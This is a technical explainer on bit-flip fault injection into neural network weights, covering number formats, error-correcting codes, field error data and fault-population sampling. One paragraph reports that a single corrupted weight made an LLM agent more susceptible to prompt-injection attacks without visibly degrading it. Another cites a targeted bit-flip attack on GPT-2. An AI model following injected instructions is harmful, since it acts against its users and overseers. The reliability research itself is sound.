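# Random bit flips in neural network weights: one-flip and two-flip fault models and how many injections they need

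## Background: stored weights, soft errors and fault injection

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight multiplies one of the values passing through the network, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Hardware sometimes corrupts the stored weights by changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which engineers call a bit flip. To estimate the harm, they flip randomly chosen bits on purpose and count how often the network then fails. Many studies flip exactly one weight bit per trial (the one-flip model), while others flip exactly two (the two-flip model).

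### Weights and their bits

After training, weights are read-only data. A program copies them into memory once, and the network reads the same copy for every image it classifies or word it generates. Even ViT-Tiny, a compact image classifier that *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) tested, has 5,526,346 weights, counting every trained parameter as a weight. The larger ViT-Base has about 86 million. At 32 bits each, that is roughly 2.75 billion bits that could flip.

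Most weight formats are floating-point, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives a power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits. For ordinary values the rule is:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

The bias is a fixed number that lets the unsigned exponent field represent negative powers. The 1 before the point is not stored, since every ordinary value has it. An exponent field of all zeros is reserved for zero and extremely small numbers, and one of all ones for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

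In FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.02 is stored as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The sign bit is 0 because the weight is positive. The largest power of two below 0.02 is 2^−6, or 0.015625, and 0.02 divided by 0.015625 is 1.28. The exponent field therefore holds −6 + 127 = 121, or 01111001 in binary. The mantissa holds the 0.28, and the closest 23-bit value is 2,348,810 out of 8,388,608, or about 0.27999997. Decoding adds the 1 back and multiplies by 2^−6, which gives about 0.0199999996, close enough to 0.02 for practical purposes.

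| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Bias | 0.02 in memory | Value on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 127 | 0 01111001 01000111101011100001010 | 0.0199999996 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 15 | 0 01001 0100011111 | 0.0200043 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 127 | 0 01111001 0100100 | 0.0200195 |
| INT8 | one 8-bit signed integer | none | 00010100 | 20 × 0.001 |

According to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), FP32 was the historical default, and modern training mostly combines it with a 16-bit format. BF16 keeps FP32's full exponent but has less precision, while FP16 has more precision than BF16 but a narrower range. INT8, which has no exponent, is common for running trained networks efficiently. Software stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale that many weights share, sometimes after subtracting an offset called the zero point. For example,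 if the largest weight in a layer is 0.127, a scale of 0.001 lets software store that weight as 127 and a weight of 0.02 as 20.

Bits are numbered from the right, starting at 0. In FP32 the mantissa occupies bits 0 to 22, the exponent bits 23 to 30, and the sign bit 31. The top exponent bit is bit 30 in FP32 and bit 14 in both FP16 and BF16. Some papers count from the left, which makes the top exponent bit in FP32 bit 1, so it is worth checking the numbering before comparing results. In every floating-point row of the table the top exponent bit is 0, as it is for any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude. Flipping it makes the weight enormous, whereas flipping bit 0 in FP32 changes 0.02 by about a ten-millionth of its size.

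### How a bit comes to flip

A soft error corrupts data but leaves the hardware intact, so the memory cell works as before once the correct value is written back. The classic cause is radiation, and Rauch's lecture slides, *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, describe the mechanism. A charged particle crossing the silicon frees electrons along its track. The electric field in the circuit collects part of that charge, and if the collected charge exceeds a threshold, called the critical charge, the cell changes state.

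Some of these particles come from the chip's own packaging. In the late 1970s Intel found random failures in one of its memory chips and traced them to alpha particles from small amounts of uranium and thorium in the ceramic lid. Rauch recounts that the ceramic supplier's plant was using water contaminated by tailings from an upstream uranium mine. Other particles result from cosmic rays, which hit the atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. Neutrons carry no charge and cannot upset a cell directly, but a fast neutron can shatter a silicon nucleus into charged fragments, which can.

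Beam experiments have shown that radiation can flip bits in a network's weights. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) put a spiking neural network (a kind that passes brief pulses between its units) in a neutron beam for about seven hours and found 492 flips in its weight memory of 262,144 bits. The network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits stayed at around 82% in these runs, but it was using only about 4% of that memory. Larger AI chips are vulnerable too. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a proton-beam test of a TPU, Google's AI accelerator, whose main memory produced one uncorrectable error for about every 44 rad of radiation dose. Some data also came out wrong with no error flag, which engineers call silent data corruption.

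How much radiation contributes in an ordinary machine room is less clear. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) compared neutron counts with the error logs of two computing clusters in Barcelona. One had logged 4.5 million corrected memory errors in two years, and the other, a prototype without error correction, had logged 25 million errors in one year. The study found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors in either cluster. Both clusters were only 100 metres above sea level, and the paper recommends repeating the analysis at higher altitude. The result is still a good reason not to treat "soft error" and "cosmic ray" as synonyms. Electrical interference and marginal memory cells also flip bits.

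The rate also depends heavily on the type of memory. Ko and colleagues compare two field studies, which found 0.07 errors per device per month for conventional memory in ByteDance's servers and 35 for the stacked high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI accelerators. They caution that a single permanent defect can generate many errors in fast memory, so the 500-fold gap partly reflects broken hardware. An injection study starts with a bit that has already flipped, so researchers can run one without knowing the cause. They do need to know how many bits flip together, partly because many memories use an error-correcting code, such as SECDED, that repairs a single flip.

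### Why a corrupted weight stays corrupted

Besides weights, a running network holds temporary values, called activations, that it computes afresh for each input. A flip in an activation disappears when the next input overwrites it. Nothing overwrites a weight. Once a stored weight flips, every later calculation that reads it uses the wrong number, until someone reloads the model or some repair mechanism rewrites that location. On a server that keeps a model loaded for weeks, the fault can last for weeks. (A flip in a temporary copy, for example in a processor's cache, lasts only until the chip fetches the weight again.)

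Fault injection experiments make weight faults last longer than activation faults. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) kept each weight fault in place while the network classified 1,000 images, but injected a new activation fault for every image. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) shows the effect of persistence, using single flips injected into three language models. Average accuracy on HumanEval, a test of writing code, was 42.43% without faults. A flip in an activation while the model was reading the prompt affected one pass through the network and lowered accuracy to 40.18%. A flip in a weight at the same stage stayed for the whole answer and lowered it to 38.23%.

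Weight faults persist, but they do not always reduce accuracy more than activation faults. Huang and colleagues tested this on ARC, a multiple-choice test where the first generated word settles the answer. When faults struck just as the model produced that word, accuracy was 73.41% with activation faults and 75.82% with weight faults, against 76.31% with none. An activation fault at that moment affects the answer directly, and a weight fault cannot do more damage through later words because the answer is already settled.

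A lasting fault matters more the longer a model works on a task. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied language models that act in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in the same weight and left it corrupted until the task ended. They then replayed one such fault across a benchmark of attacks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time with the fault and 31% without it, while the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. The researchers had picked this fault because it had already caused one security failure, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows that a single corrupted weight can shift a model's behaviour across many tasks without any visible breakdown.

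### Injecting a fault

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and observing the result. A radiation beam is the most realistic way to do it, but it requires a specialised facility and the finished device. Simulating the chip's circuitry captures much of the hardware detail and runs slowly. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, point out that injection in software is less accurate than either, and that its advantage is practical: it needs no particular hardware and can start before the chip exists. Nearly all large studies of weight faults use it. A single injection goes like this:

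1. Run the intact network on a fixed set of test inputs and record the outputs or the accuracy. One such reference run can serve all later injections.
2. Draw a weight and a bit position at random.
3. Save the original weight, then invert the chosen bit. In code, this means treating the weight's bits as an integer and applying exclusive-or with a number whose only 1 is in the chosen position.
4. Run the corrupted network on the same inputs.
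5. Compare the result with the reference and record whether it meets the definition of failure.
6. Put the original weight back.

For the two-flip model, steps 2 and 3 apply to two bits. A campaign is a planned set of injections. Skipping step 6 ruins the campaign because the faults accumulate, so the hundredth trial of a one-flip campaign tests a hundred flips.

The comparison in step 5 also assumes that the network would give the same output twice if there were no fault. Language models often choose words partly at random, so Huang and colleagues turned off this randomness and always took the most likely word. Rubey and colleagues instead ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault as a baseline.

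The time each injection takes limits how many a campaign can include. Bhaduri and colleagues needed about ten seconds per trial on ViT-Tiny when they reloaded the entire model each time. Trials on a network four times the size took 1.9 seconds once they restored only the block of weights they had changed, kept the test images in memory, and tested on 128 images instead of 1,000.

### From every fault to a sample of faults

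An exhaustive campaign tests every possible fault. ViT-Tiny has 5,526,346 weights of 32 bits each, which gives 176,843,072 possible single-bit faults. Testing them all would take about 56 years at ten seconds per fault, or more than ten years at 1.9 seconds. There are far more possible pairs of flips than single flips.

Engineers therefore inject a random sample of the possible faults and estimate what fraction of all of them would make the network fail. Opinion polls work the same way. A poll of about a thousand people can show roughly how a country of many millions will vote, almost regardless of the country's size, provided that every voter had the same chance of being selected.

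On a very small network, researchers can check sampled estimates against a full count. Bires and colleagues tried all 9,437,184 single-bit activation faults in their test setting for ResNet8, an image classifier, then estimated the failure rate of each layer and bit position by sampling. A conventional sampling method needed 740,354 injections and their own needed 34,934. The average errors of both stayed within the one-percentage-point target. The experiment is evidence that sampling works, but it does not measure how fragile weights are, because the faults were in activations.

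A fault-injection campaign uses the share of failures in a sample to estimate the failure rate, which is the share of all possible faults that cause a failure. Bhaduri and colleagues made 16,538 injections in ViT-Tiny and counted 485 failures, an estimate of 2.93%. They counted a trial as a failure if it produced infinities or NaNs, or if accuracy fell below 50% or dropped by more than a set tolerance. Another 234 trials lowered accuracy slightly, and counting those as failures would have raised the estimate to 4.35%. Both estimates assume that a flip has happened, so how often a machine fails per year also depends on how often its bits flip.

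The margin of error is the distance from the estimate to either end of the range around it. Here it was 0.34 percentage points, giving a range from about 2.6% to 3.3%. A 99% confidence level means that if someone repeated the whole campaign many times with fresh random draws, about 99 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. With a fixed number of injections, a higher confidence level widens the margin.

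Both terms account only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the sample was drawn. This sample was somewhat biased because the researchers first picked a block of weights at random and then a weight inside it, so each weight in a small block was far more likely to be selected than each weight in a large one. Any such estimate is also an average over random faults, so it doesn't limit how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the bits. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack on the language model GPT-2 that caused a 73% loss of accuracy by flipping one bit in each of 10 to 128 selected weights.

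## Choosing between one flip and two: what memory protection leaves behind

Whether a campaign should flip one bit or two depends largely on the memory that holds the weights. If the hardware corrects every one-bit error before the network reads the weight, a one-flip campaign measures damage that never happens. The main argument for flipping two bits builds on this, and also depends on how the error-correcting code, usually SECDED, handles two flips.

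### How SECDED works

SECDED stands for single-error correction, double-error detection. The memory controller stores a few check bits with each block of data, called a word, and tests them whenever it reads the word. Each check bit is set so that the number of 1s in a chosen group of positions is even. One flip in the group makes that number odd, and the check fails. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) gives the standard method for choosing the groups. Positions are numbered from 1, check bits go at the powers of two, and each check bit covers every position whose binary form contains that power.

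Four data bits are enough to show how it works. Suppose they are 1011. They go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go into positions 1, 2 and 4:

- Check bit 1 covers positions 3, 5 and 7, which hold 1, 0 and 1, so it is 0.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 3, 6 and 7, which hold 1, 1 and 1, so it is 1.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 5, 6 and 7, which hold 0, 1 and 1, so it is 0.

The seven bits are now 0110011. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. There are already four, so the eighth bit is 0.

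Now flip position 6. Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the flipped bit. The total number of 1s has also become odd, as it must after a single flip, so the controller inverts bit 6 and the data are right again. (If the total is odd but checks 1, 2 and 4 all pass, the eighth bit itself flipped and the data are fine.)

If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail. The failed checks add up to 5, but bit 5 is correct. The total number of 1s is even, which a single flip cannot produce, so the controller leaves the word unchanged and reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips can defeat the scheme. If positions 3, 6 and 7 flip, only check 2 fails and the number of 1s is odd, exactly as if bit 2 had flipped. The controller inverts bit 2, reports a successful correction and returns 0000 instead of 1011.

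Larger words need fewer check bits per data bit. For 64 data bits, seven checks can fail in 128 combinations, enough to distinguish the 71 data and check positions and the case of no error, and an eighth check bit covers the whole word. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement of 64 data bits and 8 check bits as the standard for error-correcting DDR4 modules. A common variant, the Hsiao code, has no whole-word check bit. Instead, it puts every position in an odd number of groups, so one flip makes an odd number of checks fail and two flips make an even number fail.

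Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, simulated every combination of three to eight flips in a 72-bit Hsiao word. Of the 59,640 triple flips, 56.45% led to a false correction that corrupted a fourth bit, and the rest raised an alarm. Of the quadruple flips, 99.18% raised an alarm and 0.82% went undetected. A SECDED word on its own corrects any single flip and flags any double flip, so silent corruption takes at least three flips.

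### The case for each model

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, assume that a modern GPU's registers, caches and memory all have error correction. Because this would remove single flips, they inject only double flips into weights, inverting two random bits of one weight in each trial. For faults in the arithmetic units, which memory error correction does not cover, they inject both single and double flips.

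Huang and colleagues use single flips by default, including for language models on GPUs, because not every GPU or on-chip memory has full error correction and because one flip is the smallest possible disturbance. In a supplementary experiment, two flips in the same weight lowered accuracy slightly more than one flip did.

Bires and colleagues used single flips only to test their sampling method. They say explicitly that they are not concerned with the realism of the fault model and that real faults may flip several bits, so their use of single flips is not evidence that hardware faults flip only one bit.

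Huang and colleagues' point about incomplete protection applies to a good deal of hardware. Geissler and colleagues note that designers typically protect only selected critical blocks of memory because protection requires extra computation and chip area. According to Kim and colleagues, low-power and cost-sensitive systems often leave out the controller's error correction altogether. The point about the smallest disturbance concerns method. Injecting one flip per trial lets researchers identify which bit caused a failure, which is useful on any hardware but doesn't indicate how often such a flip gets past the protection.

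### What a GPU does with a double error

As Sun and colleagues say, SECDED cannot correct two flips in a word, but it does detect them. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the GPU then stops the bad data from spreading, and the affected program is terminated. The driver marks the page of memory containing the fault as unusable, and at the next reset the hardware replaces the faulty row with a spare. NVIDIA lists these features for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell designs, which include the A100 and H100 GPUs that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments.

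*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the log of one such event on an H100. A job had been running for almost 23 hours when the GPU reported a double-bit error. The job failed 11 seconds later and the machine took no new work for about 19 hours, but nobody received a wrong answer from a corrupted network.

Containment sometimes fails. NVIDIA's *Error Containment* states that in rare cases an uncorrectable error may affect every program on the GPU. On the H100s in Cui and colleagues' study, containment failed after 8% of uncorrectable memory errors. The GPU needs a reset after such a failure. Even these errors appear in the log, so they are unlikely sources of silent data corruption.

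A program can keep running after memory protection detects an error. Raji and colleagues propose giving each weight its own SECDED code and setting the weight to zero when the code detects two flips. To simulate a double flip in such a system, a fault injector should set the weight to zero instead of inverting two of its bits.

Two flips can still reach the network unnoticed in several ways:

- **Parity instead of SECDED.** A single parity bit per word detects any odd number of flips and misses any even number. One flip raises an alarm and two pass silently. The error report of an H100 server that Lenovo reproduces has separate counters for parity errors and SECDED errors in on-chip memory, which suggests that some of that memory has only parity.
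- **Correction without double-error detection.** Kim and colleagues describe the code inside DDR5 memory chips, which has 8 check bits for every 128 data bits and only corrects single errors. If the system adds no code of its own, the chip repairs one flip, but two flips leave it as two wrong bits, or as three if the chip "corrects" a healthy one.
- **Two codes that interfere.** Kim and colleagues cite an estimate for a single-error-correcting code inside the chip combined with SECDED in the controller. The inner code turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors, and SECDED then miscorrected about 55% of those. Multiplied together, about a quarter of double errors became silent. DDR5 has a design rule that confines such false corrections to a small region, typically 16 bits, but the current high-bandwidth standard, HBM4, has no such rule.
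- **Flips outside the code's reach.** A flip that strikes before the controller computes the check bits, or after it has tested them, is invisible to the code. The same is true of single flips.

Parity and correction-only codes are the best arguments for a two-flip model because both stop one flip and let two through. Ordinary SECDED, the usual justification, is a weaker argument because it also stops two. Where two codes interfere, the network can receive three or four wrong bits, so even there a two-flip injection is only an approximation.

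Sun and colleagues' experiments measure how much harm two flips in one weight would do if they occurred, so their results are not the silent failure rate of a GPU with working SECDED.

### The same word is not the same weight

Both language-model studies put their two flips in one weight. Huang and colleagues equate this with a double error in one memory word, treating each 16-bit weight as a word. But error correction works on blocks of data that each have their own set of check bits, and a block usually holds several weights.

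A 64-bit word holds two FP32 weights. Wherever the first flip lands, 63 data bits remain for the second, and 31 of them belong to the same weight. If all pairs are equally likely, both flips hit the same weight with probability 31/63, or 49.2%. Four FP16 or BF16 weights fit in the same word, and the probability falls to 15/63, or 23.8%. Longer words lower it further:

| Weight format | 64 data bits | 128 data bits | 256 data bits |
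|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 31/63 = 49.2% | 31/127 = 24.4% | 31/255 = 12.2% |
| FP16 or BF16 | 15/63 = 23.8% | 15/127 = 11.8% | 15/255 = 5.9% |
| INT8 | 7/63 = 11.1% | 7/127 = 5.5% | 7/255 = 2.7% |

The check bits can flip too. A 72-bit SECDED word has 2,556 possible pairs of flips. In 512 of them, or 20%, one flip hits a data bit and the other a check bit, so only one weight bit is wrong. In another 28, both flips hit check bits and the data is unchanged. Both flips land in the same FP32 weight in 38.8% of all pairs, and in the same 16-bit weight in 18.8%.

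On these figures, an injection campaign that puts both flips in the same 16-bit weight covers fewer than a quarter of the random double errors in a word. The other double errors put one flip in each of two weights stored close together, which may do more or less harm. A model of random double errors should therefore draw both bits at random from the whole protected word, whether or not they land in the same weight.

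### Neighbouring cells, interleaving and chipkill

That calculation assumes that the two flips in a word are independent, but in practice they rarely are. An H100 with 96 GB of memory holds about 12 billion 64-bit words, so two random flips would have about a one in 12 billion chance of landing in the same word. Most double errors in a word therefore have a common cause, such as one particle upsetting neighbouring cells or a fault in a circuit that serves several cells.

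If the memory stores the bits of a word side by side, two adjacent flips almost always hit the same weight. A 64-bit word has 63 pairs of adjacent bits, and 62 of them lie within a single weight if the word holds FP32 weights, or 60 if it holds 16-bit weights. The same-weight model is therefore a good one for clustered flips, provided that the campaign draws adjacent bits and not any two.

Chip designers often avoid storing a word's bits side by side because of such clusters. In an interleaved memory, one row might hold bit 0 of four words, then bit 1 of the same four words, and so on. A particle that upsets two neighbouring cells flips one bit in each of two words, and SECDED corrects both. Without error correction, the same strike in this layout would corrupt two weights, usually at the same bit position. NVIDIA uses neutron-beam measurements to decide how much error-correction logic a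 design needs and to qualify the failure rate of on-chip memory with interleaved cells, according to *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024).

Chipkill protects against larger clusters of bit errors, up to the loss of an entire memory chip. It spreads each word across many chips, so that each chip contributes only a small group of bits, called a symbol. The code corrects whole symbols, however many of their bits are wrong. In the AMD version that Kim and colleagues describe, two successive 4-bit transfers from one chip form an 8-bit symbol, and two additional chips hold the redundancy. According to Thunig and colleagues, chipkill uses up to 30% more energy and lowers performance, because each access activates many chips.

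High-bandwidth GPU memory cannot use chipkill in this form because each access reads from a single device, leaving no other chips to rebuild the data from. HBM4 instead has a stronger code inside the device. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses 32 check bits for each 32-byte block and can correct any number of flips within one aligned group of 16 bits. If those groups line up with the weights, HBM4 would correct any two flips in the same FP16 or BF16 weight, so the usual two-flip experiment would simulate a harmless event.

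HBM4 also reserves 16 bits per block for a code in the memory controller. Designers could use these bits for SECDED. Most systems instead use them for a checksum that only detects errors, because it misses about 0.002% of bad patterns, compared with about 0.4% for SECDED.

### What beams and field logs show

The most detailed measurements of error patterns in GPU memory come from *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021), which tested a GPU with HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, in a neutron beam. About 74% of the errors involved a single bit, and 22.6% involved several bits of the same byte. Only 0.11% were two-bit errors spread over different bytes and different data pins. Most of the remaining 3% or so corrupted more than three bits across a wider area.

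These proportions support one-flip campaigns for unprotected memory, since three errors in four were single flips. The next most common error was a cluster of flips within one byte, which lies inside a single weight in every format from INT8 to FP32. Two bits drawn at random from a whole word, let alone a whole network, represent very few real events. The main caveat is that a beam produces only radiation errors. It can also damage memory cells, so the researchers had to identify and filter out the intermittent errors that damaged cells caused.

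Field logs include every cause, but they are less informative about the number of bits. Cui and colleagues analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois:

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Period | 895 days | 146 days |
| Double-bit errors | 1 | 17 |
| Repeated single-bit errors at one location | 33 | 7 |
| All uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |

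The H100s had about one double-bit error per 125,000 GPU-hours, while the A100s had only one in total over 9.6 million GPU-hours. One event is too few to estimate the A100 rate reliably, and the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory, but the difference is still too large to assume the same rate for all GPUs.

NVIDIA's driver treats repeated single-bit errors as uncorrectable and replaces the memory row, although no word necessarily had two flips at once. These errors made up 33 of the 34 uncorrectable errors on the A100s, so using that total as a count of double flips would overstate them by a factor of 34. Repeated errors at one address also suggest a failing cell more than a soft error.

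Delta's logs don't show the ratio of single to double flips, because the GPUs correct isolated single-bit errors without logging them. Kim and colleagues, reviewing other field studies, report that permanent and intermittent faults increasingly outnumber soft errors as memory cells shrink. In DDR5, most errors stay within a small region but can corrupt up to 16 bits in one access, typically because neighbouring blocks of cells share a driver circuit. A two-flip model understates how many bits such faults can corrupt.

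### Matching the model to the memory

The choice also depends on what counts as a failure. A study of availability should include the crashes that double errors cause, and can count them without running a neural network. A study of silent corruption should inject only errors that get past the protection. For SECDED, this means drawing three or more flips in a 72-bit word, running the decoder, and testing the network with whatever data the decoder accepts as good.

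| Protection | One flip in a word | Two flips in the same word | What to inject for silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the network | Reach the network | One flip as the main campaign, plus clusters within a byte |
| Parity | Raises an alarm | Pass unnoticed | Two flips in the same protected word, adjacent if the layout keeps neighbours together |
| Single-error correction only | Corrected | Can pass as two or three wrong bits | Two flips in the same word, followed by the decoder's own change |
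| SECDED | Corrected | Raise an alarm and usually end the program | Three or more flips in the same word, plus one flip for any unprotected buffers |
| Chipkill and other symbol codes | Corrected | Corrected within one symbol; otherwise the outcome depends on the code | Clusters too wide for the code to correct, passed through its decoder |

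## Defining the set of possible faults and drawing from it uniformly

Estimating a failure rate requires correctly defining the fault population (every corruption the fault model allows) and sampling from it uniformly. Both steps are easy to get wrong because an injection campaign runs normally even when one of them contains a mistake.

### Writing a fault as a mask

A mask is a string of bits as long as the stored data, with a 1 wherever a bit flips and a 0 everywhere else. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, define a corrupted weight in this way. In slightly simpler notation:

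corrupted w = decode(encode(w) ⊕ m)

Here "encode" turns the weight w into its stored bits, m is the mask, and "decode" turns bits back into a number. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so it inverts only the stored bits where the mask is 1.

With a scale of 0.001, the INT8 weight 0.02 is stored as 20, or 00010100. The mask 01000000 flips one bit and gives 01010100, or 84, so the weight becomes 0.084. The mask 01000100 flips two bits and gives 01010000, or 80, so the weight becomes 0.080. Applying the same mask again restores the original weight. Sun and colleagues undo their two-bit faults this way after each run.

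PyTorch, the software library used in most of these experiments, does not support exclusive-or on floating-point numbers. The injection tool that Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* therefore reads the same memory as integers, without converting any values. They report that this made injection more than 1,000 times faster.

Joining the masks of all the weights end to end gives one mask for the network, with W·b positions for W weights of b bits each. The one-flip model allows every mask with exactly one 1. A two-flip model allows either every mask with exactly two 1s or only those with both 1s in the same weight.

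### Counting the faults

Counting the faults means counting the masks. A 32-bit weight has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of bits, where the division by two avoids counting each pair in both orders. For the 5,526,346 FP32 weights of ViT-Tiny, the populations are:

| Fault model | Number of faults | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | W·b | 176,843,072, or 1.77 × 10⁸ |
| Two flips in the same weight | W·b(b−1)/2 | 2,741,067,616, or 2.74 × 10⁹ |
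| Two flips in the same 64-bit word | (W/2)·64·63/2 | 5,570,556,768, or 5.57 × 10⁹ |
| Two flips anywhere | W·b(W·b−1)/2 | 1.56 × 10¹⁶ |

Only about one in 5.7 million pairs of bits in the whole network lies within a single weight. A campaign of any practical size that draws from all these pairs will almost certainly include no same-weight pair, so its results don't measure the effect of same-weight faults. "Two random flips" is therefore an inadequate description of a fault model, because it doesn't specify whether the two bits are drawn from the whole network or from one weight.

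At ten seconds per injection, testing every pair of bits in the network would take about five billion years. However, the number of injections a sample needs hardly depends on the number of possible faults, N, once N is large. For the same reason, the common mistake of counting weights instead of bits is harmless. Bhaduri and colleagues used the number of weights, about 5.5 million, as N in their sample-size formula, although each trial flipped one of a weight's 32 bits, so the population was 32 times larger.

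Which bits are included matters far more. Bhaduri and colleagues included every trained parameter, while Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the linear layers (those that multiply by a matrix of weights) inside a language model's repeated blocks. In *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) report an 11.8% failure rate for the image classifier VGG-16 when only exponent bits are flipped. The exponent is 8 of the 32 bits in FP32. If flips in the other 24 bits were harmless, the rate over all bits would be 11.8% × 8/32, or about 3%.

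A trial also involves test inputs. Gräfe and colleagues' tool, PyTorchALFI, can change the fault for every image, for every batch of images or only after a full pass through the test set. If the fault changes for every image, each trial pairs one fault with one image, and the failure rate averages over faults and images. Bhaduri and colleagues instead kept each fault in place for 1,000 images and judged it by the network's accuracy on them. The two methods can give different failure rates for the same network and the same set of bits.

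### A fixed number of flips or a bit error rate

Many studies set a bit error rate, here called q, and flip each stored bit independently with that probability, as Fuengfusin and Tamukoh do, so the number of flips varies from trial to trial. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, choose a set number of bits across the whole network and divide it by the number of vulnerable bits to get a rate. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) gives each weight an independent chance of corruption and flips exactly one bit in each corrupted weight, so two flips can't happen in the same weight.

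A network with N = W·b bits has on average λ = N·q flips per trial. The probability of exactly k flips follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [N! / (k!(N−k)!)] · qᵏ · (1−q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

When k is much smaller than N, the fraction in brackets is very nearly Nᵏ/k!. When q is also tiny, the last factor is very nearly e^(−λ). Together these give the Poisson distribution:

P(k) ≈ λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Dividing P(2) by P(1) leaves λ/2, so with a small expected number of flips, pairs are rare compared with single flips. For ViT-Tiny the probabilities are:

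| Bit error rate | Expected flips | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00018 | 99.98% | 0.018% | 0.0000016% | almost 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.018 | 98.2% | 1.7% | 0.015% | 0.00009% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.18 | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 | 17.1% | 30.2% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 17.7 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | over 99.99% |

Wen and colleagues list typical bit-flip rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage, and up to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation. Their table includes no time span for these rates, but one is needed because flips accumulate for as long as the weights stay in memory.

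Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk include time in the set of possible faults in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*. They average the error rates from three field studies of older DDR2 and DDR3 memory and get 0.057 soft errors per million bits per billion hours. For a program that uses one mebibyte for one second, the probability of one flip is 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ and the probability of two is 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷. They conclude that injecting one fault per run is enough for short programs.

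A network may stay loaded for much longer than a second. At the same error rate, ViT-Tiny would average 0.00009 flips a year, and single flips would still outnumber pairs by about 23,000 to one. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would average 0.064 flips a year, and the ratio would fall to about 31 to one. These ratios hold only for independent flips, and clustered errors make pairs much more common.

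The two approaches fit together neatly. Under a bit error rate, every mask with k ones has the same probability, qᵏ(1−q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. So the trials that happen to contain exactly two flips are a uniform sample of pairs anywhere, and a campaign with a fixed number of flips simply selects that case in advance. Schirmeier and colleagues use the law of total probability to put the cases back together. If pₖ is the failure rate with k flips, then:

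P(failure) = P(1)·p₁ + P(2)·p₂ + P(3)·p₃ + …

For small λ, the first term is about λ·p₁, and pairs of flips contribute (λ/2) × (p₂/p₁) times as much as single flips. Pairs would therefore matter only if they caused failures far more often than single flips do.

Since λ is N·q, the first term also equals q times N·p₁, where N·p₁ is the number of single-bit faults that cause a failure. At the same bit error rate, a larger network can therefore fail more often even if the same fraction of its single-bit faults cause failures. Bhaduri and colleagues estimated this fraction at 2.93% for ViT-Tiny and 3.18% for ViT-Small, which has about four times as many weights. These fractions correspond to about 5.2 million harmful faults in ViT-Tiny and 22 million in ViT-Small, so ViT-Small would fail roughly four times as often at the same bit error rate.

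Schirmeier and colleagues show that the percentage of faults that cause a failure can be misleading on its own. In a toy program, 48 of 128 possible faults cause a failure, or 37.5%. Adding four instructions that do nothing raises the number of possible faults to 192 and lowers the rate to 25%, although 48 faults still cause a failure. Padding a network with unused weights would lower its failure rate in the same way.

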